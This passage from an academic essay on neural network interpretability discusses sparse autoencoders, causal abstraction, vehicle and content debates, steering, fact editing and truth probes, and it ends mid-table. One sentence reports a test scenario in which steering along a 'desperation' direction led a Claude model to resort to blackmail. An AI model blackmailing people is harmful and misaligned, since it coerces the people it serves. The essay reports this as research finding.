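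Other predictions do separate them. If D₁ breaks, the circuit works as before, whereas an implementation that really used B₁ would start to make mistakes. The two should also learn differently if further training introduces a new standard for when the first pair matches. A system that uses B₁ can correct its final answers by changing only how it computes B₁, but changing D₁ in the circuit doesn't affect the answers, and D₂ has to be relearned as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard include further learning among the things a good explanation should predict, so their position can handle this case, but it requires much more than accuracy on a held-out test set. They cite one study, by Huang and colleagues, in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. More work of this kind would support their view.

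The permissive notion of implementation also creates a problem for their account of content, on which whatever implements a variable of the algorithm inherits its content. If nearly every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, its states would inherit the contents of all those algorithms' variables, including variables that only the map computes. Inheritance is plausible only for matches that meet the more demanding standard, which requires the network rather than the map to compute the variables.

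## Whether vehicles and contents are uniquely determined

Two careful analysts can study the same network and identify different vehicles. They can also agree on the vehicles but disagree about whether naming their contents adds anything to the explanation. These disputes are independent. A network could have exactly one correct set of vehicles even if assigning contents to them were only a convenient way to describe it. Contents could also help explain a network that has several good ways to pick out its vehicles.

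### One direction or several

Whoever trains a sparse autoencoder chooses how many directions it can learn, and this choice affects which directions it finds. A small autoencoder may have one direction for punctuation marks in general, while a larger one trained on the same activations has separate directions for question marks, full stops and commas. Researchers call this feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which gives this example, also describes feature absorption, in which the general direction remains but stops responding in some of the cases that a more specialised direction covers.

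Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether splitting is only a matter of resolution, in which case the largest autoencoder would have the complete list of directions. They added directions from larger autoencoders to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstructions by supplying information it had missed. Others made the reconstructions worse because the smaller autoencoder already had similar directions, so the same information was counted twice.

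The larger lists were more complete, but their items were not more basic. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder can learn six directions, one for each colour and one for each shape, and it uses two of them to rebuild a blue square. A larger autoencoder can learn nine directions, one for each combination, and it uses only one of them to rebuild the same square. The sparsity penalty favours the nine directions, although they add no information. Leask and colleagues found signs of this when they trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. A direction for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They advise analysts to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

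Both lists rebuild a blue square equally well, so we can't choose between them by reconstruction accuracy, but interventions might help. If later layers respond to blue in the same way whatever the shape, there is a good case for a separate vehicle for blue. If some later neuron responds only to blue squares, the combination matters as well.

Even at a fixed size, the directions an autoencoder learns depend on its random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B and found that different runs shared only 30% of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, differing only in initialization. They counted a direction as recurring in another run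 if that run had one within about 45 degrees of it. On average, a direction recurred in about 75% of the other runs, though many recurred in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

The unstable directions were less important. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstructions, and to GPT-2's predictions, than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But the unstable directions from different runs spanned much the same subspace, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two people can describe positions in the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east, the other north-east and north-west.

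When runs disagree about the directions within a subspace, there may still be correct directions that this method can't find. Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a synthetic test in which they put in the true directions themselves, and the autoencoders again recovered the subspace but not the directions. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't establish that the subspace is the real vehicle and that nothing inside it is privileged.

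### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainties of autoencoders by using networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example was a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It had learned "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1.

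They searched in two ways. In the first, they listed the parts of the network that could do the whole task with everything else removed, then looked for ways to read each unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They found 85 such circuits, with an average of about 536 readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its variables under every interchange intervention. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms on their list and found perfect matches for both, 159 in total.

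Another small network shows how two readings can both fit. It computes

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), y = max(0, 3h₁ − 4h₂),

and any positive y counts as 1.

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

An analyst can read h₁ as "at least one input is 1" and h₂ as "both inputs are 1". The output is 1 when the first is true and the second is false. But each unit takes a different value in each row of the table, so the analyst can also choose different cutoffs between true and false. With those cutoffs, reading h₁ as "both inputs are 1" and h₂ as "at least one input is 1" also fits every row.

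We can test the two readings by intervening on h₁. We run the network with both inputs at 0, but give h₁ the value 1 from a run in which one input is 1. On the first reading, "at least one" is now true and "both" is still false, so the output should be 1. On the second, nothing has changed, so the output should stay at 0. The network computes y = 3, which counts as 1, so the second reading is wrong.

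Some of the 45,000 explanations might therefore fail a stricter test. Others may reflect redundancy. If a network has two routes to the answer and either is enough, each qualifies as a circuit, but there is still a single correct description, which is that the network has both. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Neither point rules out the 159 matches, which had already passed every interchange intervention. Those matches also use ordinary groups of units, unlike the contrived maps in the theorem about unrestricted alignment.

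As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A bigger network, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can run such a count on a large language model, so it is unknown whether such models also have many explanations.

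### One true decomposition?

Many researchers write as if a network had one correct division into parts. Williams and colleagues quote Sharkey and others, who write of "carving neural networks at their joints", and Bereska and Gavves, who write of the search for "the true, disentangled features".

This view has some support. The network that stored red, round and shiny reads only its three directions, although others would also reconstruct its single-property vectors. A description in terms of those three therefore fits the computation better, regardless of what anyone wants to know. Shea defends realism for a related reason. Countless processes could produce the same behaviour, so a theory that attributes representations to a system should identify which process the system actually uses.

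Williams and colleagues instead favour pluralism, the view that the best way to divide a network depends on the question. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without arguing about which level is the real one, and they can still explain a neuron's firing by its ion channels. Likewise, one direction for all of chemistry may be enough to stop a model from discussing the subject, but explaining why it confuses two elements requires a direction for each. Pluralists can therefore accept feature splitting, which would be a problem only if there had to be a single correct level of detail.

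This pluralist reply is persuasive when the finer parts fit inside the coarser ones. It helps much less with the two readings of h₁, which describe the same unit at the same level but predict different results for the same intervention, so a difference in purpose can't make both correct. Méloux and colleagues anticipated the reply and fixed both the behaviour to explain and the kind of simplification allowed, so that their explanations would be genuine rivals.

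If two decompositions predicted the same effects for every intervention, it would be less clear what calling one of them true would add. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. The most defensible position is probably realism about the effects of interventions and pluralism about the level of detail.

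### Finding the same vehicle again

Neuroscientists typically check that a pattern is real, and not a product of their instruments, by finding it again at another time, in another animal or with another tool. Mace argues in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that realists about vehicles depend on this check, but that nobody knows how to apply it because nobody has settled what has to match.

Researchers can mark the group of neurons involved in a memory by making active neurons glow with a fluorescent protein. To identify the "same" group in a second animal, they could look for the same spatial arrangement, the same connections between the cells, or the same downstream targets. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, since connections differ between brains and change within a single brain. Electrical signals raise a similar question, because researchers could compare single spikes,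 whole sequences of spikes or average rates.

Mace argues that a better detector would not help, because checking it would require already knowing which patterns are vehicles. Stimulating or silencing a pattern is not precise enough either. In practice, researchers make patterns comparable by describing them more coarsely, for instance by smoothing the spikes or averaging over a group of animals. This may group together patterns that the brain treats differently, so Mace concludes that coarser description vindicates neuroscientists' practice but not realism about vehicles. In a later essay, *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace adds that one can't change one part of a brain while holding the rest fixed. Molecules, synapses and groups of cells therefore all remain candidates for the vehicle of a memory.

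That premise doesn't hold for artificial networks, where an analyst can rerun the same input with one number changed and the others held fixed, and the weights don't drift from day to day. The analyst can therefore also test coarse descriptions. In the hand-built network for two pairs of objects, for example, the analyst can swap the two states that both count as "different" and check that the output never changes. A neuroscientist who smooths a spike train can seldom run the equivalent test.

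The difficulty of saying what counts as the same vehicle does carry over to neural networks. Even the evidence that separately trained networks form similar clusters depends on the choice of distance measure. The 45-degree limit that Gerasimov and colleagues used is also a convention, and moving from directions to the subspace they span is the kind of coarse-graining Mace describes. The problem is most serious for claims about networks in general. Someone who only wants to understand one network can compare methods by their interventions on it, and doesn't need to find the same vehicle in others.

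### Populations that resist division

In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, Burnston argues against a different assumption, that distinct parts of the brain are the vehicles for distinct contents and act on one another in stages, like the steps of an algorithm.

Burnston's main case is an experiment by Mante and colleagues. Monkeys watched a field of moving coloured dots and, depending on a cue, judged either the main direction of movement or the main colour. They answered by looking to one side or the other. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice, so no group of cells was dedicated to any one of them. The researchers therefore analysed the population as a whole and found a direction in its activation space for each of the four. Movement and colour both affected the population's state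 whatever the cue was, but only the one the monkey was cued to judge moved it along the choice direction.

Shea divides this system into one vehicle for the cue, another for the input, which varies in movement and colour, and an output that drives the choice. Burnston asks why we should not count two input vehicles, or a single vehicle that varies in three ways, and sees nothing in the data that could decide between these counts. The stages are also hard to find, because the population's state has a position along all four directions throughout the trial.

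Burnston still believes in vehicles, but in a weaker sense. A system has distinct vehicles for several contents if variation in each content has its own effect on how the system's activity develops and these effects help the system do its task, even if the vehicles consist of the same cells.

Interpretability researchers can accept most of this, because their usual candidate for a vehicle is already a direction across many units. The point also applies to artificial networks, since Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on the task and explained its behaviour in the same terms. The argument against stages is weaker for networks whose layers run in a fixed order. In the trained two-pairs network, for instance, the separate comparisons were gone by the third layer. Whether movement and colour make up one vehicle or two may have no answer in either kind of system, but leaving the question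 open does not seem to hurt the analysis.

### Is content only a gloss?

Analysts who agree on the vehicles may still disagree about the contents. The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that vehicles and their computations are real, but treats contents as a "gloss" that scientists add for their own convenience. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) sets out her argument in order to oppose it. Egan holds that content can explain something only if scientists use it to distinguish one state from another and some natural relation determines it, independently of what scientists find useful to say.

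Egan thinks that a state's content is neither essential to it nor uniquely determined by what the state varies with. The mathematical function a state computes identifies it, and this function can stay the same while the content changes. A brain state that varies with faces also varies with face-like shapes and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, researchers write "face" because it tells readers what the work is about. The theory itself consists of the function, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the facts about which internal states vary with which things outside. Egan considers that enough to explain both success and failure.

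Artificial networks make this easy to see. People could use the hand-built network to compare shapes, faces or arrows without changing its weights, and the account of its arithmetic would be the same each time.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that Egan can't be a realist about vehicles and a pragmatist about contents. Neuroscientists find a vehicle by looking for signals that vary with something they already take to be its content, such as a cue or a feature of the stimulus. They then revise the vehicle, the content and the supposed function together, and may end up with a different kind of vehicle. Mace and Roskies suspect that Egan's view will end up as either pragmatism or full realism about both vehicles and contents.

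This fairly describes how people find vehicles, but the search may rely on contents that the finished theory doesn't need. Mace and Roskies allow that a complete theory might describe the system in purely causal terms, though they think leaving out the search would misrepresent the science. Their argument is weaker for artificial networks, where some searches need no contents. Probes and alignment searches start from labels that someone has chosen, but autoencoders and parameter decomposition don't, and the analyst interprets the results afterwards.

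Heemskerk tries to meet both of Egan's conditions, using Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face cells in macaques. The study described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for shape (where the features lie) and 25 for appearance (such as skin texture). Some cells responded mainly to shape and others mainly to appearance, but both kinds computed the same function. Each cell multiplied the numbers for the face by its own weights and added up the results. Heemskerk argues that the researchers therefore distinguished the two kinds by content and not by function.

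Egan's obvious answer is that cells with different weights compute different functions in a finer sense. If a face is reduced to two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a cell with weights (1, 0) gives 3 and a cell with weights (0, 1) gives 2. Heemskerk replies that the mathematics doesn't explain why a cell has these weights, or what they have to do with recognising faces. The second point seems right. We can see from the arithmetic that the first cell passes on the first number, but we understand how this helps a monkey recognise a face only once we know that the first number measures shape.

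Egan could reply that the facts about what varies with what already cover this, but those facts include far too much, since faces also vary with hands. Heemskerk therefore restricts content to what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, but the cells it connects to respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50. An experimenter can read the colour from the neuron, but the rest of the brain can't, so the difference between green and blue isn't part of the neuron's content. Harding's use of probes as stand-ins for later layers rests on a similar idea. Chang and Tsao only proposed how later areas might decode the cells, but in an artificial network an analyst can check how later layers decode the units.

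If how the system works determines the content, the content is not a gloss in Egan's sense. This is a limited objection to Egan, because Heemskerk accepts only contents that researchers have defined precisely, like Chang and Tsao's measure of shape, and agrees with Egan that "face" is a gloss in Chang and Tsao's study. By that standard, many of the short labels that analysts attach to directions would also be glosses, even where the directions do have a content that is harder to put into words.

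Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, thinks that philosophers can explain why talk of representation helps science without first defining representation. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach would probably think of its electrical states as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. Thinking of it this way would suggest models of the machine and show which part of a model corresponds to which part of the hardware. Causal abstraction begins in much the same way, with the analyst projecting a familiar algorithm onto a network. Richmond's account explains why such projections are useful, but an analyst can't use it to determine whether a particular state has misrepresented a noun as a verb.

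### Networks as idealised models

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) grants that activations can represent in the sense familiar from neuroscience, by helping a system reach some goal, but asks whether a trained network represents its subject the way a scientific model does. Most terms of a simple statistical model stand for something in the world, such as a person's height. But physicists have also modelled fluids as particles hopping around a grid in discrete steps. That model predicts large-scale flow quite well, even though the grid doesn't correspond to anything in the fluid.

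According to Duede, deep networks are like the grid in that their inputs and outputs stand for things, but in general we have no good reason to think that their hidden units and weights do. Researchers trained one network to predict a chemical property of materials and reported that its early layers grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, while later layers captured interactions between them. They took this as evidence that the network had learned chemistry. Duede objects that building one mathematical function out of others is not the same as building complex concepts out of simple ones. Duede also argues that if every unit helps to represent everything, changing a single weight or retraining the network changes what every unit contributes, so a unit's content would be arbitrary.

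The second argument works against single units in networks of that kind, but not against vehicles that reappear when the network is retrained, such as clusters and stable directions. Othello-GPT, which has states for individual squares of the board, seems to be a clear exception to the general claim, but researchers could confirm this only because they already knew the rules of Othello. A chemist who hopes to learn something new about materials from a network's hidden layers has no such check, and for that purpose Duede's caution still seems right.

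## What analysts gain by identifying vehicles and mediators

Most analysts want to know when a model will make mistakes, to change its behaviour, or to find out whether it is being honest. Simpler methods exist for all of these, such as asking the model, rewording the prompt or training the model further. Finding vehicles and mediators is useful in practice only if it works better than these methods, or works where they don't.

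### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A model that passes its tests may still fail when users phrase things differently. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures from internal variables. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks whose mechanisms researchers already at least partly knew. The model had to complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, judge whether a price lies within a range, recall facts, answer multiple-choice exam questions, and follow an instruction. They then changed details that should not affect the right answer, such as the language of the names or the currency, and kept the changes that made the model less accurate.

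Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still computes the variable that it used on familiar inputs. In the task with names, this variable is the position of the correct name, first or second. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new sentence and record the part of the activation vector that carries the position.
2. Copy this part into runs on familiar sentences that the model completes correctly.
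3. Count how often the model now chooses the name in the expected position.

Suppose the correct answer to the new sentence is the first name. In the familiar sentence "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Anna gave a drink to", the model should then switch from "Tom" to "Anna". If it chooses correctly in nine out of ten runs, the new sentence scores 0.9. A low score suggests that the model has not computed the position properly, so its answer to the new sentence is probably wrong.

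Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler predictors. One is the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. The other is a probe at the last token of the prompt, trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table shows the chance that each method scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Task and inputs | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
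|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.999 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Prices, familiar | 0.793 | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Prices, another currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Exam questions, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

In the price task, the probe predicted better than the simulation on familiar inputs but did little better than guessing when the currency changed, while the simulation's performance fell much less. Across all five tasks, the simulation predicted best under eight of the ten changes. One exception was the instruction task with longer texts, where a version of the confidence score reached 0.931 and the simulation reached 0.860.

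The simulation and the probe differ in more than the location they use, so this comparison alone can't show that location matters. But Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the located variables. It scored 0.806 with names in another language, compared with 0.607 for the probe at the last token, and 0.665 with reworded sentences, compared with 0.444. This is good evidence that a state the model uses is a safer basis for prediction than one that merely correlates with success, although the two probes scored almost the same in the exam and instruction tasks.

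This method is limited in what it can catch. If the analyst works out the expected position from the new sentence, they already know the right answer. If they work it out from the model's answer, a model that cleanly computes the wrong position will get a high score, because the copied state and the answer agree. The method also requires a hypothesis about how the model does the task. Exam questions in law and algebra share little except their format, which may be why simulation gained so little there.

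A large causal effect is not enough either. Some states in early layers passed the interchange test almost perfectly but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They propose using prediction to choose between two alignments that do equally well on interchange interventions. This is close to what Geiger and colleagues recommend when they tie computational explanation to generalisation. It also gives analysts a test that a contrived alignment map should be less likely to pass.

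### Steering a model along a direction

Steering, which Anthropic's researchers used with Claude's emotion vectors, replaces the activation vector *h* with

h_new = h + αw,

where *w* is the chosen direction and α sets the strength. If *w* is a direction for baseball, the hope is that the model will bring up baseball without losing track of what the user asked.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding such directions with ordinary prompting and further training. It tested 500 concepts for each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the labels of autoencoder directions. For detection, each method had to recognise texts that contained the concept. For steering, another language model gave each output separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,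 so a fluent, relevant text that never mentions the concept gets 0, while scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

| Method | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
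| Autoencoder direction, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder direction, chosen by how well it detects | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Autoencoder directions did badly at both detection and steering, even though the concepts came from their own labels. Choosing the direction that best detected each concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The gap between detection and steering is clearer for the linear probe, which had nearly the best detection score and one of the worst steering scores.

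### Why a good detector can steer badly

Reading a property and changing it place different demands on a direction. Suppose a concept has strength *c*, an unrelated topic has strength *n*, and two units have the activations

x₁ = c + n and x₂ = n.

The best direction for reading the concept is (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ = *c* whatever the topic is. But adding (1, −1) to the activations raises *c* by 2 and also lowers the topic value *n* by 1. To raise only the concept, an analyst has to add (1, 0). The difference between average activations with and without the concept is a multiple of (1, 0) if the topic is equally common in both sets of examples. This may help explain why steering with that difference worked better than steering with the probe in AxBench.

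A direction may also track something that has little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish autoencoder directions that respond to patterns in the input from those that promote recognisable words in the output. One direction in an early layer responded to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as if "primary" had just appeared in the text. A direction in a later layer promoted "hair", and when they amplified it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few directions scored highly for both responding to input patterns and promoting output words. Those that responded to input patterns were common in early layers, and those that promoted output words were common in late ones.

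Arad and colleagues then kept only directions that clearly promoted their words when amplified after a neutral opening. For autoencoder directions in the larger Gemma model, Wu and colleagues had reported steering scores of 0.191 and 0.140 at the two layers. Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter and 0.546 and 0.470 with it, so the filter accounts for only part of the large gain over the earlier scores. The filter also discards concepts whose directions fail the test, so the higher averages seem to cover an easier set of concepts.

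Poor labels were probably part of the problem too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled autoencoder directions with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering came close to LoRA for several subjects but still did worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that also selecting directions by their effect on the output made little difference. The tags were simpler than the original labels, which helped prompting as well. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a direction does than for running a product.

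In a *Circuits Updates* note, Anthropic researchers Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) examined what directions in a Claude model feed into. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, they found two directions that were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The ineffective direction connected mainly to later directions for colour codes in programming. When they asked for the hex code of green, suppressing that direction changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

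They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking directions. In each group, only one direction steered the model on a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. An average rank of 0 means Claude always put the right direction first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each direction | Average rank of the right one |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
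| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The improvement is modest, and ten groups are a small sample. Still, the two green directions make a good case that an account of content should include how the network uses a direction, because similar-looking texts activate both. In a blackmail scenario like the one in Anthropic's emotion study, only one of several "desperation" directions made Claude Haiku 4.5 turn to blackmail. It was also the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

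Most analysts still choose directions by how strongly they correlate with a behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the highest-scoring directions was not the best policy across several tasks. Someone who only wants text about baseball is better off writing a prompt. Directions are more useful when a prompt can't easily express the change, or when the analyst wants to know what an internal state does.

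### Locating and editing facts

Steering affects a model only while it is being applied. An analyst who wants to correct a fact permanently can change the weights, and it seems natural to look first for the ones that store the fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues reported that MLP blocks in the middle layers mediate factual recall while the model processes the subject's name.

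Their method, causal tracing, measures a kind of indirect effect. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". The analyst adds random noise to the starting vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. The analyst then restores the original activations at one position in a few neighbouring layers. If the probability recovers to 0.47, the tracing effect is

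(0.47 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) ≈ 0.51,

so these activations restore about half of what the noise destroyed.

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, treats a weight matrix *W* in one MLP block as a store of keys and values. The key *k* is the vector that the block produces internally for the subject, and *Wk* is the information it then adds to the residual stream. To make the block return a new value *v* for this key, one can use, in simplified form,

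W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk).

Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*. For a key at right angles to *k*, the added term contributes zero, so the edit doesn't change the output for that subject. Real keys overlap, so ROME adjusts the formula to limit the effect on other subjects. Meng and colleagues found that edited models also gave the new answer to reworded questions, without changing their answers about other subjects. They took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLP blocks store facts.

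In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at various layers, edited the fact at those layers, and recorded how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1. If tracing showed where to edit, larger tracing effects would go with more successful edits.

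Tracing effects had almost no connection with editing success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. Tracing placed many facts outside the layers that researchers normally edit, but edits within those layers still worked on them.

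One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, and when they scored edits on reworded questions or related subjects. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in any of these experiments. The figure was highest in the noise experiment, which closely resembles tracing.

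Editing one variable can change a model's answer even when a different variable carries the fact. Suppose a model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" when z₁ + z₂ is positive. Here z₁ carries the fact and equals 3, while z₂ equals 0. Adding noise to the subject's name sets z₁ to 0, and restoring z₁ brings the preference back, so tracing correctly identifies z₁. But setting z₂ to −5 makes the sum −2, so the model answers "Rome" even though z₁ is still 3.

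*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that the original facts remain encoded in a model after editing, and that the edit keeps them out of the output by causing excessive attention elsewhere in the model's computation. A sparse mask over the weights, trained on a small set of edits, reversed this effect and recovered original answers for facts outside that set. If this is right, an edit can change a model's answers while leaving the vehicle of the old content intact, so an edit meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only suppress it.

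Tracing also does not reliably identify a single layer. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) got layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These layers tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so tracing may still identify the region fairly well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with edits meant to make a model's answers more truthful. An earlier study had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, then made the answers more truthful by shifting those heads' activations. Wang and Veitch confirmed that this simple shift worked much better at the selected heads than at random ones. They then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The trained edit at the selected heads did about as well as retraining the whole model, but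 trained edits at random heads were often just as good, so the success at the selected heads is weaker evidence than it seems that truthfulness is located there. Of 24 randomly chosen single heads, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had done well on the probes.

A trained edit can change the output through almost any component with enough influence on it, much as a flexible alignment map can supply an algorithm's answers. These results therefore show that a successful edit is weak evidence of location unless edits elsewhere fail, and that a correct location may be a poor guide to where to edit. They don't prove that the 16 heads are irrelevant to truthfulness, or that tracing is wrong about where information about a fact flows. Location has still helped at the coarser level of choosing a token. Hase and colleagues note that tracing drew attention to the last token of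 the subject's name, and ROME works better on average when it edits the computation at that token than at others.

The located parts can also move during retraining. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked the components behind various tasks while training Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B further. The important components changed substantially, even for a task that the model could already do well, and attention changed more than the MLP blocks. An analyst who freezes everything except the parts located beforehand may therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to rely on. Chen and colleagues think that restricting updates to located parts has looked successful mainly because researchers tested it on factual knowledge, which depends heavily on the more stable MLP blocks.

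It would help to know in advance when localised editing will be worthwhile. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of failures by AI agents, looked for an easy measurement that would predict whether localised editing would beat training by imitation. None of the measurements it tested did, though the researchers replicated one success with localised editing.

### Detecting what a model takes to be true

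If analysts could tell from a model's activations which statements it represents as true, they could compare these with its output. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using simple statements that are clearly true or false, such as that a city is in a particular country. Probes trained on one set of statements often worked on sets about other subjects. Marks and Tegmark also moved activations along the directions they found, which made models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements had more effect than directions from ordinary trained classifiers, which fits the example with *c* and *n*.

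In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that two earlier kinds of probe could do well on statements like those in their training data but fail on the same statements with "not" added. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should be able to classify "Paris is not in France" if it can classify "Paris is in France".

One of these methods, which uses no labels, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. Truth meets this requirement, but so do other properties. If a statement is what most people would say, its negation usually isn't, so the method could find popular opinion instead. Labels don't fully solve this, because the people who write them can share popular misconceptions.

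In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions for treating an internal state as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which one would expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence:** its verdicts fit together, so that it doesn't rate both a statement and its negation as probably true.
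- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects, for example in both geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the state guides what the model goes on to do.

The first condition makes sense even though beliefs can be false, because if a state were wrong about nearly every statement, there would be little reason to say that it stood for their truth. A state can meet the conditions to different degrees, so it can be more or less like a belief.

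Later research shows how hard the last two conditions are to meet. Huang and colleagues' last-token probe did worse than guessing on reworded sentences, which bears on uniformity. The probe was for whether the model would answer correctly, not whether it takes a statement to be true, so this isn't a direct test of belief. But it is the same kind of failure, and a lie detector would have to work on unfamiliar wording.

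In Wang and Veitch's experiment, the heads that the probes selected were no better than random heads for making the model's own answers truthful. They had a small advantage when the model only had to rate answers that someone else had written. Wang and Veitch suggest that the selected heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" even if they have no special role in what it writes, but they don't regard their results as rigorous evidence of this.

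A better test of use would change whether the model internally represents a statement as true or false, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Suppose a model states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and a probe classifies the statement as true. The analyst changes the model's internal state so that the probe classifies it as false. If the model then corrects itself and stops recommending Sydney to someone looking for the national parliament, the state functions in some ways like a belief. If the model only becomes more likely to print the word "false", the state may affect only that answer. Even the first result wouldn't show whether the model believes the statement or only supposes it, as it might while writing a story.

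### Which claims the evidence supports

Much of the disappointment with steering, editing and truth probes comes from expecting one kind of evidence to support another kind of claim. Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using Judea Pearl's three levels. Associations concern what tends to occur together, interventions concern what happens when someone changes a variable, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case if a variable had been different. Evidence at one level doesn't by itself support a claim at a higher one.

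Applied to truthfulness, their scheme gives roughly the following guide:

| Evidence | What it supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
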